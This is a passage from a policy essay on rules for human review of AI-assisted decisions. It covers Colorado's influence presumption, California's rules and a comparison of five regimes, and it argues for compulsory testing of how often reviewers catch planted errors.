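- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output.

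In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything but the ranking.

An earlier version came closer to requiring a measurement. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two alternative standards. Under the first, an AI's output fell outside the law only if its effect was trivial, and an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output, which is the unaided choice. Under the second, the output could fall outside the law if independent factors had played a significantly larger role, and the list of evidence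 did not mention a judgment made before seeing the output. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the second would be easier for firms to satisfy.

The department chose the second for its October draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported that choice. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) noted that the draft also accepted "other contemporaneous evidence". An employer could presumably have offered a recorded first choice as such evidence.

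The choice of standard could matter a great deal to the example office. Its follow share of 43% is hardly trifling, but under the second standard its lawyers could argue that other factors determined most of the choices. Neither draft defined influence as a follow share, so a court might measure influence differently or not at all.

The Chamber also objected to the presumption itself. In the October draft, it applied when the AI's output was consistent with the decision, and Crenshaw argued that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reached the same answer on her own would look as if she had followed the AI. The objection is right that agreement alone doesn't show influence, as the three approvers who all signed plan B for the school roof illustrate. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output, rather than agreeing with it, triggers the presumption.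 Disagreement counts as evidence against influence, even if the approver disagreed only to look independent.

But the Chamber's alternative has the same fault. The Chamber wanted the department to rely on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review. Those facts show that she could have decided differently, but they don't show that the AI had no effect on her. To test whether it did, an employer can hide the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results. The presumption at least puts the burden of proof on the employer, which can run such a test.

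### Review after a complaint

Colorado also uses human review as a remedy. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", but the employer must provide it only where it is "commercially reasonable". Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) explains that the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant available evidence and "not simply default" to the AI's output. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the employer 45 days and bar AI from assisting in the review.

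Excluding the AI makes this second review more like an unaided choice, although the reviewer may already know the original outcome. Reversals would be useful evidence about the first approver's mistakes, but like appeals against Cigna's denials, they would be a poor measure of her overall error rate.

The person also receives a notice explaining the AI's role. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), since revised, included a sample notice to a student about a scholarship decision, with the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome". The rules also required notices to be accurate and not misleading. A school whose reviewers catch almost no errors would have trouble defending the word "verified", but only if someone had tested them with planted errors.

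These duties have limited force for now. Staney notes that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and firms have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Procedure instead of performance

California's rules for automated decisions apply from the same day as Colorado's, but to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

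The five sets of rules look for similar things.

| Rules | Authority | Competence | Information examined | Disagreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change it | All relevant data | Actual influence on results |
| EU AI Act | To disregard or reverse output | Training and competence | The system's limits and output | Not specified |
| British regulator's guidance | To go against the recommendation | Enough to go against it | All input data and other factors | How often and why reviewers reject output |
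| California | To make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret output | Output and other relevant information | Not part of the test |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | To conduct their own review | Expertise in the subject | Substantial information besides the output | A decision against the output |

Colorado also considers whether the reviewer had enough time, which the Cigna doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per denial would have struggled to show. None of the five laws requires a catch rate, a false-refusal rate or any other test of the reviewer's performance.

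An approver can therefore meet most of these requirements and still rubber-stamp plans. The approver who knew the plans well but always chose the randomly marked one would pass, because her employer could prove that she had read the documents, had enough time and expertise, and was free to refuse.

Procedural rules do have advantages. An inspector can check them in a firm with one approver, where a catch rate would mean little. They also expose arrangements that could never work, such as a reviewer who has no power to refuse. And a person who has lost a job can use them to challenge that decision, whereas an average catch rate wouldn't show whether her reviewer was paying attention that day.

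### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. If the oversight doesn't work, its main effect is to make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the front-line worker who signed off.

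The low catch rates in many of the experiments support the first part of his argument. The studies of child welfare staff in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County are evidence against it. The claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't cite a human reviewer as a safeguard.

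Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price partly defend human review in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They identify several roles for a reviewer besides correcting errors, including explaining the decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down, and treating the person affected with respect. The share of errors caught would be the wrong test for a reviewer whose job is to listen to a rejected applicant. The three scholars also criticise existing law because it often requires a human without specifying the human's role.

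This is a good reason to keep people in some decisions, but it doesn't show that they make the AI safer, and organisations that rely on that claim still need evidence for it. Another defence is that weak review can be better than none, as it is in the example office if flawed plans do enough harm.

Green doesn't propose simply removing the reviewer either. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

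### Making tests compulsory

Hsu and colleagues' draft for the financial industry would also keep testing reviewers after the system is in use. The EU's retraining rule for baggage screeners is a legal precedent for this. So lawmakers can require a performance test, at least for a task with a clear right answer.

Leaving the tests voluntary gives employers a reason not to run them. An employer in Colorado that measured a follow share of 72% would have produced strong evidence that its AI materially influences decisions. A competitor that never ran the test could offer training certificates and reading times as proof of review. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by requiring all employers to test, or by promising not to penalise a firm for a poor first result if it fixes the problem.

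A legal minimum would have to cover false refusals as well as caught errors. Small employers can't plant enough errors to get a precise result, but a regulator could pool results from firms that use the same product and similar approval screens. If 30 firms each planted 20 errors and approvers caught 35% overall, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, or wider if catch rates varied a lot between firms. The pooled rate would be too coarse to judge any one approver, but it could reveal a product whose users rarely catch its mistakes.

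Hiring is in one way easier to test than repairs, because an employer can plant an invented applicant. If the approver accepted a wrong recommendation about that applicant, no real person would lose a job, as long as the invented applicant didn't take a real one's place on the shortlist.
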